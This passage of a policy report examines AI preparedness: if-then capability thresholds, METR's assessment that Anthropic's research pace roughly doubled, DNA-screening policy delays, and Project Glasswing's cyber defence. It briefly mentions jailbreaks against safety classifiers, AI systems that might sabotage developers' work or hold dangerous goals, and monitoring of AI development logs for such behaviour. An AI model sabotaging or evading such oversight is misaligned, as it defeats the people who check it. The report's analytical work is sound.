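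All but one of the 13 capabilities generally had to be prepared in advance. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 at once, so a government with most of them might still fail. Existing institutions could cover more of the response to biological and cyber threats.

The method also still relies on some prediction. It counts every scenario equally, so a type with more scenarios in the library gets more weight. Every scenario in this library fits at least two of the government's five worlds for 2030, but most fit "Take-off" better than "Slow Burn". Ratings for actions that no government has taken are informed guesses. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method identifies what a government should have, but not when to invest in it.

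### Which preparations need a date

Sarma and colleagues distinguish investments that are worthwhile on any timeline, such as technical expertise in government, from policies that make sense only on some. Strict near-term safety requirements, for example, make sense if powerful AI is close, while waiting to see how AI affects jobs makes sense if it isn't. Sarma and colleagues also warn that preparing too much can do harm. Badly designed rules can favour large companies over new ones, hold back defensive uses of AI, and deter inventions that nobody can count because they were never pursued.

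Knowing when a capability will arrive matters most for preparations that are expensive to maintain. Suppose a limit on the speed of AI development costs 1 unit a month and has to be in force for the 12 months before a dangerous capability arrives. A government that knows the arrival date pays 12 units. If the capability could arrive at any time between one and five years from now, a government that wants to be sure of having the limit in force in time may have to start it now and pay up to 60. But a government loses little by choosing years too early which agency would lead in an AI emergency, because that arrangement costs almost nothing to maintain.

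| Preparation | Does it need a date? |
|---|---|
| Name a lead agency for each kind of AI crisis | No, it is cheap and useful in most scenarios |
| Practise running the water pumps by hand | No, it also helps after a storm or an ordinary attack |
| Write a law that lets officials cut off computing power | Not to write it, but using it requires evidence of a threat |
| Build a system for paying workers who lose their jobs to AI | Not to build it, but payments can follow observed job losses |
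| Buy protective equipment that expires after five years | Yes, unless the government keeps replacing it |
| Limit the speed of AI development | Yes, because the cost grows every month |

For security, Sarma and colleagues would act once a capability has been demonstrated, without waiting for commercial use. That is still too late for any measure that takes longer to put in place than the capability takes to spread. For hacking skills, this includes almost any new law. Their advice that security planners assume the shorter of the plausible timelines partly allows for this.

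Forecasts are still useful in a plan that doesn't depend on one. Sarma and colleagues consider specific dates unreliable, but trends in compute and investment, and the general shift towards earlier dates, much more robust. A government can use such evidence to decide when to move from cheap preparations to costly ones. Sarma and colleagues suggest, for instance, that planners should abandon assumptions of slow progress once AI can complete software projects of several weeks unaided or does more than half of AI research. The week-long tasks in METR's November results are close to the first of these signals.

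Mengesha and colleagues likewise want governments to revisit their tables at signposts agreed in advance. Sarma and colleagues would use a signal to prompt a reassessment rather than trigger an automatic response, because the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee. AI companies go further in their if-then commitments by specifying the response as well as the signal.

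## Capability thresholds and early warnings at AI companies

An if-then commitment takes effect when a capability is reached, so a company can act on foresight without believing any particular date. In 2026, Anthropic came so close to one of its own thresholds that informed people disagreed about whether the company had already crossed it.

### How foresight becomes a duty

The commitment begins with a threat model, which describes who might do harm, what steps they would take, and which steps AI would make easier. In the hypothetical water-pump case, the threat is a criminal without specialist knowledge who uses an AI agent to break into the control system. The AI company's threshold is three successes in ten attacks on a replica plant, which is meant to mark the point where such a break-in becomes realistic. The promised safeguard is the filter.

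Attacking the replica is slow and expensive, so the company also needs a cheaper early-warning test, with a lower pass mark, that it can run on every new version of a model. When a model passes, the engineers start building the filter and schedule the full test, even though the model may be harmless. The safety margin between the early-warning level and the threshold has to cover both weak elicitation and the progress that models make while the engineers work.

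The allowance for progress can be calculated. Suppose that the threshold corresponds to a time horizon H, the safeguard takes L months to build, the company tests every T months, and horizons double every *d* months. A model may reach the early-warning level the day after a test, so the company can lose T months before it notices. The early-warning level A should therefore be no higher than

A = H × 2^(−(L + T)/d).

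If the threshold is a time horizon of 160 hours, a filter takes 6 months to put in place and tests run every 3 months, the warning should come 9 months before the threshold is reached. That is at about 66 hours if horizons double every 7 months, or about 28 hours if they double every 3.6 months. Setting an early-warning level therefore involves forecasting the growth rate, even if the policy contains no dates.

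Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, included a sixfold buffer in effective compute, a measure that combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the algorithms. Anthropic explains in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that it dropped the figure in October 2024 because the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be. It also lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six, because frequent testing had left testers too little time to make the tests good.

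A fixed buffer also provides less time when progress speeds up. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, the rate Anthropic uses as an illustration, a sixfold buffer lasts almost 10 months. If progress is twice as fast, it lasts about 5 months.

### Forecasts in the companies' frameworks

In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promised to forecast how risks would develop so that it could prepare safeguards in advance. The April 2025 version sets requirements based on what a particular model can do. A model with "High" capability needs safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development.

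Google DeepMind's framework, as revised in 2025, comes closer to requiring a forecast. Its early-warning tests have an alert level meant to show that a model might reach a dangerous capability before the next round of tests. The company therefore has to estimate how far models will progress in that interval, but it doesn't have to publish the estimate.

Anthropic's policy lets a forecast count for only one threshold, the automation of AI research, which the company treats as met if it either observes or expects a certain speed of progress. The company does not have to say when it expects that speed. In each of these versions, a company can therefore comply by testing its existing models, without telling outsiders when it is likely to reach the next threshold.

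The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, requires companies that sign its safety and security chapter to divide serious risks into tiers and describe the safeguards each tier would need. They must also estimate when they reasonably foresee having a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their existing models has reached. The estimate may be a range or a probability distribution and may draw on surveys and joint forecasts, but the company must justify it and state its assumptions.

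This is an improvement because regulators can compare a date with how long a law would take to come into force. But the code is voluntary, and signatories give their full frameworks only to the EU's AI Office. They have to publish at most a summary, so outsiders may never be able to check how accurate the dates were.

Outside organisations have given the companies low marks. In July 2025 SaferAI, a French non-profit, rated their risk management and gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33% and Google DeepMind 20%. The same month, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, gave the three companies C+, C and C− for safety overall. No company got more than a D for its plans to keep very advanced AI under control. These marks are more than a year old, and Anthropic has since thoroughly rewritten its policy. A grade for a written framework also does not show whether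 a company will recognise when a model has reached a threshold.

### Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research

AI that speeds up AI research could make every other dangerous ability arrive sooner and with less warning. Under the version of Anthropic's policy that took effect on 8 July 2026, the threshold is crossed if the company's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of progress.

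The second has a numerical test. If *r* is the present rate of progress in overall capabilities, *r*₁ the fastest rate that lasted for at least three model generations before AI contributed much, and *r*₂ the rate Anthropic would now expect without AI's help, then both of these must hold:

r ≥ 2r₁ and r ≥ 2r₂.

It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, is a substantial cause of the doubling, and that the trend would lead to even faster progress.

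Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold, for a ninefold gain in effective compute. At twice the rate, the gain would be 81-fold. Making researchers twice as productive would speed up progress by much less, since they also need computing power for their experiments.

Anthropic introduced the comparison with the historical rate, *r*₁, to settle a case that had come up in discussion. Suppose models used to improve by 10 points a year on some index. Without AI, progress would by now have slowed to 5 points a year, but AI keeps it at 10. AI has doubled the rate relative to what it would otherwise be, but progress is no faster than before. Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed, because such a trend may simply continue, and the threshold is meant to detect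 the start of runaway self-improvement.

That is a defensible definition of runaway progress, but a poor measure of how much a company depends on its AI systems, which account for half of its progress in this example. Anthropic has a separate threshold for the danger that AI systems with extensive access might sabotage the company's work.

### From "very low" risk to "may imminently meet"

In February 2026 Anthropic published a risk report, the first of a series due every three to six months, and argued that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, written with access to some private material, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported this judgement. Models had reached the top scores on most of the relevant tests, so the company was relying mainly on a survey of 16 employees.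 In May METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections.

The next report came out in August and covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July. One of them, Model 2, appeared stronger than any model the company had released. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) notes that Anthropic did not intend to release it but was not slowing development in general. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code Anthropic added to its products and systems. The company thought AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, and it was less confident than before because its tests were nearing the limit of what they could measure.

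METR also read Anthropic's private version, where the conclusion was less firm. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. Anthropic wrote publicly that AI had sped up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate in the private version was just under 2. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

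In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in November 2026, METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Both judgements can be right, because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger. But a warning is useful only if it leads to preparation, and readers of Anthropic's public report would have thought the models had not yet crossed the threshold.

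In its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (1 September 2026), a document describing the models' tests and safeguards, Anthropic again judged the risk from automated research to be low. Its two reasons were that the model remained well below the ability of human researchers and that its effect on the pace of research was "in line with current trends". METR's outside tests were consistent with this. But the second reason is reassuring only if the current trend is slow, because a model that maintains an already doubled rate of progress is also in line with the trend.

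Two months later, in the documents for its planned public share offering, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Under the policy, an expected doubling of progress meets the threshold just as an observed one does. By writing "may", Anthropic stopped short of declaring the threshold met, which it would have done if it had written that it expected progress to double.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

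METR published its own measurement on 5 November. Its staff had worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They interviewed around 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but used free access to Anthropic's models for its analysis. It did not request or receive access to the unreleased models, so it relied on the company's records of their performance.

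The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the composite scale described earlier. METR found that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This and evidence that METR could not publish led most of the team to the estimate mentioned earlier, that the pace was about twice the old one for well-specified tasks only.

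The interval understates the uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the scale. When METR varied its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR considered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would mean that some of the acceleration is not real. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do, which would make comparing their scores misleading. If the first explanation is correct, Anthropic is well below its threshold.

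Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who saw only Anthropic's public models could argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump, with no lasting change of pace. The unreleased models make that argument hard to maintain. Adding the most recent of them raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier system card, to about 1.9. An outside forecaster who waits for product launches will therefore see an acceleration later than the company does.

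METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. On these figures, AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.7 times the old one, which is also the figure Lifland and colleagues drew from the assessment. Anthropic's employees disagreed about AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause.

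METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's researchers had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. The researchers could still publish their main conclusions and indicate where something was missing, but outsiders can check only part of the evidence. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, agreed with many of the conclusions, acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check, and thought it hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

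The reason for the redactions is fair, since publishing a recipe for faster AI research would increase the danger. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial position, and no outsider can tell which of the two motivated a given redaction. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

### Had Anthropic crossed it?

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. The day after the assessment appeared, Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She argued that progress had been about twice as fast for a year and that AI was probably the main reason it was still so fast. The policy requires only that AI be plausibly responsible, and METR's guess of 80% easily meets that standard.

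It is less clear whether the rate has doubled in the sense the policy requires. If the 95% interval is read loosely as a probability distribution, there is roughly a 40% chance that the true ratio is above 2, before considering other ways of analysing the data. The baseline is also open to dispute. The policy calls for the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, but METR compared the past year with a period that was fairly slow for Anthropic, which makes the ratio larger. But AI was already helping to write code during that period, which makes the ratio smaller than it would be against a period without AI.

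Within a week of METR's report, Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 and again decided that the model did not cross the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, accepted the company's decisions on biological weapons and misalignment but objected strongly to this one. Mowshowitz's broader complaint is that the company gathers a lot of data, sees that the numbers have gone up, and then makes an overall judgement without stating what number would have changed it.

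Neither side can show from the public evidence that it is right. Anthropic had probably come within measurement error of the threshold by mid-July and stayed there until November. A planner would do better to treat that as crossing the threshold, because preparing a few months early does much less harm here than preparing late. A company that has to announce the result, and perhaps change its conduct, has reasons to wait for more certainty than the data can provide.

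### A late signal of a change in research

Cotra also argues that doubling the pace of overall progress implies a far larger change in how fast researchers work. In Anthropic's example, yearly progress rises from ninefold to 81-fold. If computing power still grows threefold a year, the contribution from algorithms must rise from threefold to 27-fold. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, algorithmic progress has become three times as fast.

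Researchers find better algorithms by combining their own labour with computing power for experiments. In the simple model Cotra uses, the two matter equally, and the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of their product. Tripling the rate without extra computing power then takes nine times as much labour. If AI multiplies researchers' labour by *m*, algorithmic progress is √m times as fast, and overall progress is (1 + √m) / 2 times as fast:

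| Effective labour | Algorithmic progress | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 times | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 9 times | 3 times | 2 times |
| 16 times | 4 times | 2.5 times |

Cotra allows for uncertainty about the size and cause of the speed-up and estimates a factor of 4 to 9 for labour. Sustaining the faster pace for months takes more, perhaps a factor of 10, because new ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easier ones. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. This is close to Cotra's figure but only weakly confirms it, because staff answered the polls with emoji reactions, METR gave them little weight, and people are poor judges of their own productivity.

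The model is crude, but if it is roughly right, the policy's threshold comes late. By the time overall progress had doubled, AI would already have transformed the work of the people who are supposed to notice the doubling. A threshold at four times the effective labour would give an earlier warning. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter duties might be sensible, but it has not added any for this capability.

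Few forecasters would have given a better warning. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, and Ryan Greenblatt, whose time-horizon forecasts appeared earlier, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Anthropic's internal data were more useful than anyone's extrapolation, but few people outside the company could see them. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. Cotra warns that if each gain makes the next one faster, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, though that conclusion relies heavily on one year of data from one company.

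### Tests that can only rule danger out

Capability tests are most informative when a model fails them. If a model can't complete a one-day research task with good tools, it almost certainly can't replace Anthropic's researchers, and the company can release it without further argument. If the model succeeds, the company can no longer use this test to rule out that ability. The model may still be useless at choosing which project to start, and no existing test would directly confirm that it could replace researchers.

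As models passed the tests, Anthropic turned from measuring what they could do to measuring how much they helped, which is harder, and in February it relied on the opinions of 16 people. Different measures of help also give very different numbers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each engineer was producing eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Employees' own estimates of the gain rose to 12 times by October, while the models were improving at about twice the old rate. These figures don't contradict each other, because they measure code output, productivity and the pace of model improvement respectively. The threshold includes only the pace of model improvement.

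A company could reduce the problem by writing harder tests before it needs them. In its early policies, Anthropic promised to define the tests for the next level of danger by the time it had models at the current level. It dropped that promise in March 2025, saying that capabilities do not come in neat levels. By July 2026 it was saying openly that it could not specify in advance which evaluations it would use to decide whether a model had crossed a threshold.

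### Thresholds that change as models approach them

Anthropic has revised its treatment of autonomous AI and AI research repeatedly:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | The ability to copy itself and survive independently no longer triggers stronger safeguards, only closer study; a threshold for AI research is added |
| March 2025 | The AI-research threshold is split into automating junior researchers' work and dramatically accelerating progress |
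| February 2026 | The whole policy is rewritten |
| April 2026 | The definition of doubled progress is reworded |
| July 2026 | Progress must also be twice the fastest historical rate |

The July change took effect one week before the date the August risk report applied to. Anthropic gave reasons for each revision, and most are sensible. In April, for instance, it said that readers had found the wording about doubled progress unclear. The first threshold for autonomous AI was a guess made when nobody knew which abilities would be dangerous, and keeping it would have required costly safeguards for little benefit.

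Because the same company sets the threshold, measures the distance to it and decides whether it has been reached, an outsider who sees the definition narrow just as the measurement approaches 2 can't tell whether the new definition is better or merely convenient for the company. Anthropic publishes and explains every change, and its board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company's mission. It could also keep reporting results under the old definition for a year after each revision, so that readers could see whether the new wording had changed the conclusion. METR can make a similar comparison by running old models on a new set of tasks.

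### What a crossing would require

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of 2025 allowed the company to deploy a model only if the model was far enough from the next threshold or the required safeguards were in place, which is an if-then commitment in the strict sense. In February 2026 the company withdrew its promise to pause development if it could not make a model safe enough. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive explaining that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

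The current policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks every developer should do. For automated AI research, the plans include ambitious security projects, complete logs of AI development that AI systems search for suspicious behaviour, and a team that is better than outside hackers at finding ways around the company's safeguards. The recommendations for the industry are much stricter, and Anthropic does not promise to meet them alone. Under them, a developer should be able to make a strong case that even a hostile state could not steal its model, that no insider, including the chief executive, could misuse it, and that the model has no dangerous goals.

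Anthropic promises to delay development if it has a model past the threshold and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It also promises to delay if every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards and its own are weaker. Neither promise applies in a close race where some rivals are careless, which is the situation most people fear, though the company says it would still strongly consider a pause. Once a model crosses the threshold, if Anthropic leaves important information out of the public risk report, it must show the report to an outside reviewer who is free to criticise it. To its credit, Anthropic gave METR access in 2026 without having declared a crossing.

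*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay defending the new approach, grants that flexible rules leave more room for motivated reasoning. It argues that because AI changes quickly, a company that binds itself years ahead may spend its effort on measures that do little for safety. Anthropic adds that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace. The argument about effort is persuasive for technical details, since nobody in 2023 could have specified the right monitoring system for 2026, but it is less persuasive for deadlines. A company can leave the design of a safeguard open and still commit to having one that an outside reviewer accepts by the time a model crosses the threshold.

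Without such a deadline, the length of the warning matters more. The danger here comes from the first capable system, inside the company that built it, so the time capabilities take to spread to others gives no extra room to prepare. Anthropic announced on 2 April that it had launched its ambitious security projects. The mid-July models, which had plausibly already crossed the early-warning level, came only three and a half months after that announcement, and METR's finding that progress had roughly doubled came seven months after it.

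## What was ready when biological and cyber capabilities arrived

In July 2023, Anthropic's chief executive told the US Senate about six months of research with biosecurity experts (Amodei, 2023, *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*). Models at the time could fill in some of the steps of a biological attack that require rare expertise, but incompletely and unreliably. Extrapolating from this, Amodei saw a substantial risk that models would fill in all of them within two to three years if nobody built safeguards. Amodei was also concerned about large-scale misuse of AI in cybersecurity over the same period.

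Amodei's forecast put the danger between July 2025 and July 2026, and the first signs came slightly early. In April 2025, OpenAI's o3 matched the best team of virologists on a written test, years before most forecasters had expected. His date was therefore about right for knowledge, but it remains unproven for practical skill. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* cites a study in which non-experts using a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. But the laboratory trial with 153 novices found no significant benefit.

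### Safeguards that companies could apply alone

Anthropic began preparing stricter safeguards before it had a model that needed them. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not require these safeguards, but the company expected a coming model might. It activated them for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 without having determined whether that model needed them. According to the report, this gave Anthropic's engineers time to test and refine the measures before they were necessary, and the company could relax them later if the model proved less capable than feared.

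The main safeguard is a set of classifiers, separate programs that check requests and answers in real time and block a narrow class of information about weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic also pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, and can train new classifiers on imitations of them. To protect the model's weights from theft, Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold them. If the files take up 1,000 gigabytes and a thief can copy only 10 gigabytes a day without setting off an alarm, copying the whole model unnoticed would take 100 days.

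Anthropic designed the classifiers to stop jailbreaks that reliably unlock long series of answers, and does not promise that they will block every single fact. The security controls are mainly meant to stop criminals and other groups without state backing. But if Opus 4 was harmless, the precaution did little harm, since it used some extra computing power and blocked some legitimate questions.

OpenAI prepared similarly. On 18 June 2025, it forecast in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that coming models would reach "High" capability, the level at which they could meaningfully help people with only basic training create a biological or chemical threat. It had already put early versions of its safeguards on o3 and other models it judged to be below that level, and had used the experience to fix problems in how its human reviewers worked.

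OpenAI applied the full set of safeguards within a month. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* noted that the launch of ChatGPT agent on 17 July was the first time OpenAI had treated a model as High in biology. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent system card* calls this a precaution, because the company had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice do severe harm. OpenAI's *GPT-5*, the system card for its next major model, repeats both the decision and the caveat. A month's public notice was enough for OpenAI because it had already built its safeguards, but it would have been too short for a legislature to act.

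Outsiders could not easily tell how complete the preparations were. *ChatGPT Agent*, a review of OpenAI's safety claims, objects that the company did not say whether it had put in place the security controls its own framework requires at this level. The review adds that the standard is too vague for outsiders to disprove a claim to have met it.

Leicht notes in *Locked Down* that none of this works for open-weight models, because their users can remove the safeguards. OpenAI had warned in its June 2025 statement that not every developer would take the same precautions and that biological capabilities might soon be widely accessible. It therefore supported defences outside AI models, such as earlier detection of new pathogens and stronger screening of DNA orders. A year later, its *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) described advanced biological capabilities as increasingly available,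 and OpenAI began sponsoring access to its biology model, GPT-Rosalind, for developers of such defences.

### Two decades of proposals to screen DNA

Laboratories order synthetic DNA from specialised suppliers or make it on benchtop machines. A supplier can compare each order with sequences from dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. This screening works whichever AI model the customer used, if any, and people proposed it long before modern AI. In 2002 researchers built a virus from synthetic DNA, and one of them described the work as a warning about terrorism. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces what followed up to 2025; the last two rows of the table are more recent.

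| Date | Step in the United States |
|---|---|
| 2004 | George Church, a biologist at Harvard, proposes screening all orders |
| December 2006 | A federal advisory board recommends mandatory standards and a funding rule |
| October 2010 | The government publishes voluntary guidance |
| October 2023 | The government broadens the guidance, and President Biden orders a funding rule |
| 26 April 2025 | The funding rule is due to take effect |
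| 5 May 2025 | President Trump orders a replacement within 90 days |
| 5 November 2026 | The White House publishes the replacement |
| October 2027 | The replacement is due to be in full force |

The early delay had understandable causes. The 2006 board found that scientists disagreed about which sequences to count as dangerous and how to screen for them. Officials then chose voluntary guidance because it would be easier to update than a law and would not need a new regulator, but they took 13 years to update it. A review that began in 2018 soon lapsed, and officials did not restart it until 2020.

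Industry opposition explains little of the delay. Seven DNA suppliers formed a consortium in 2006, partly to lobby for sensible regulation before anything bad happened. Many had a commercial reason to want common rules. The price of DNA was falling while the experts who checked suspicious orders remained expensive, so careful suppliers were at a growing disadvantage. But the wish for uniform rules could also block progress. When a Maryland legislator proposed state requirements in 2021, a local technology association objected that this was a matter for the federal government, and the bill's supporters withdrew it.

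The 2025 funding rule was nearly on time. It would have required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screened their orders, starting 21 months after Amodei's testimony and about a month before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. The rule was weak because suppliers certified their own screening and federal agencies had not yet produced the promised ways to test them. Nine days after the start date, the new executive order required officials to revise the rule, and its future was uncertain for the next 18 months.

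The replacement policy is considerably stronger. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes it in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening software, and new benchtop machines must refuse any job that approved software has not authorised. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The extra time produced a better policy, but the White House could have kept the old rule in force while officials wrote the new one.

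The new policy came out 15 months after the executive order's deadline and still covers only buyers with federal funding. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that about 25% of human-pathogen research in the United States has no federal funding. Scientists quoted in a Chinese news report, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), welcomed the policy but listed further gaps. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the policy applies only to newly made machines, not to the many already in laboratories. Drew Endy of Stanford University was unsure whether NIST would get enough money to do so much work so quickly.

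Only Congress can close the largest gap. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) describes the first serious bipartisan bill to make screening mandatory, which senators introduced in January 2026. In November, NTI recommended that Congress merge it with a similar House bill and pass the result early in the session that begins in January 2027, with binding rules to follow within a year. On this schedule, the rules would start to cover private buyers in the United States in late 2027 or 2028.

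Other countries are no further ahead. Mehta and Hopkins (2026) report in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that Britain has voluntary guidance and that the European Union expects to adopt a mandatory scheme in 2027. China has no national policy, although some of its large suppliers have joined an international screening consortium. Mehta and Hopkins think a rule for the whole US market could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of the world's orders, because American buyers account for perhaps 30 to 40% of the world market and foreign suppliers would have to screen in order to sell to them.

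Even the field's own goals are still some years off. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) want more than 80% of suppliers worldwide to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to recognise dangerous orders in realistic tests.

### How long biology may stay unprotected

The length of the unprotected period depends on when dangerous biological capabilities became widely available, which is uncertain. Through most of 2025, open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading models in hacking. The first models to receive strict safeguards did so in May and July 2025. If the delay in biology was similar, equivalent models became available to download sometime between November 2025 and May 2026. The screening rule for federally funded buyers takes full effect in October 2027, so the gap would be 17 to 23 months.

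The formula gives the same result, with a lead time of 51 months from Amodei's testimony to October 2027 and a warning time of 22 to 24 months. With the 2025 rule, the lead time would have been 21 months, and these buyers would have had no unprotected period.

The estimate measures how late the policy is, not how much danger people were in. By 2024 the major suppliers commonly screened orders voluntarily, though smaller ones did so inconsistently. If models still give novices little practical help, the delay may also have begun before there was much risk.

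### Defensive tools built ahead of need

Software defenders had a head start that those working on biological defence lacked. DARPA, the US military's research agency, held its first contest for automated hacking and defence in 2016, two years before Brundage and colleagues listed automated hacking among the coming dangers. From 2023 to 2025, it ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition for AI systems that find and repair software flaws. CSIS reports that the competing systems found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software and produced patches for 11.

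This research made good use of the warning time. By the time AI models could carry out dangerous cyberattacks, engineers had already shown that machines could find software flaws and write patches for them. But the systems were prototypes, and their 11 patches were very few compared with what came next.

### Giving defenders the model first

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains why the company did not release the model to the public. In a few weeks of testing, it had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of video-processing code that automated tests had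 run five million times without detecting the flaw.

Anthropic instead gave access to large technology companies, a bank, the Linux Foundation and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, and committed up to $100 million in free use. It aimed to repair as much software as possible before other developers had equally capable models, which is how Toner recommended using an adaptation buffer. The independent developer Simon Willison agreed with the decision in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026).

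In the first weeks, the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software and other important systems. Anthropic meanwhile scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, many of them maintained by volunteers. The initial update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the state of that work on 22 May:

| Serious flaws in open-source software | Number |
|---|---|
| Flagged by the model | 6,202 |
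| Checked by security experts | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real and serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

(Some maintainers asked for reports before the experts had checked them, so the 530 include flaws that only the model had rated.)

Of the flaws that the model reported and experts checked, 91% were real, but only 62% were both real and serious. The work that followed was slow, because people had to reproduce each flaw, write a careful report, design a repair and persuade users to install it. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Anthropic expected many more patches soon, because the usual 90-day deadline had not passed and its count probably missed some. It also acknowledged that it was adding work to an overloaded system.

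Organisations that could repair their own code moved much faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Companies using a weaker public model, Claude Opus 4.7, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to these companies fixing their own code instead of waiting for outside volunteers.

On 2 June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations, including providers of power, water and healthcare. It estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, so the programme had reached only a tiny fraction of them. It expected many other AI companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, but said it knew of no developer with safeguards strong enough for a general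 release.

Leicht describes how US officials then stopped one attempt by Anthropic to widen access to Glasswing, and used export controls to take the company's Fable 5 model off the market until Anthropic had explained how its classifiers worked. Controls like these can keep a capability from attackers for longer, but they also delay defenders waiting for the same tools. By 6 October Anthropic was offering security professionals three levels of access to its best models, depending on their work.

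Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that defending the world's software might take years. The AI Security Institute's delay of 4 to 7 months would give open-weight models similar abilities between August and November 2026. Anthropic forecast that other companies would have them between December 2026 and June 2027. If the defensive work takes two years from April 2026, software would go unprotected for 10 to 20 months after others gain these abilities.

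### The PHP flaws of October 2026

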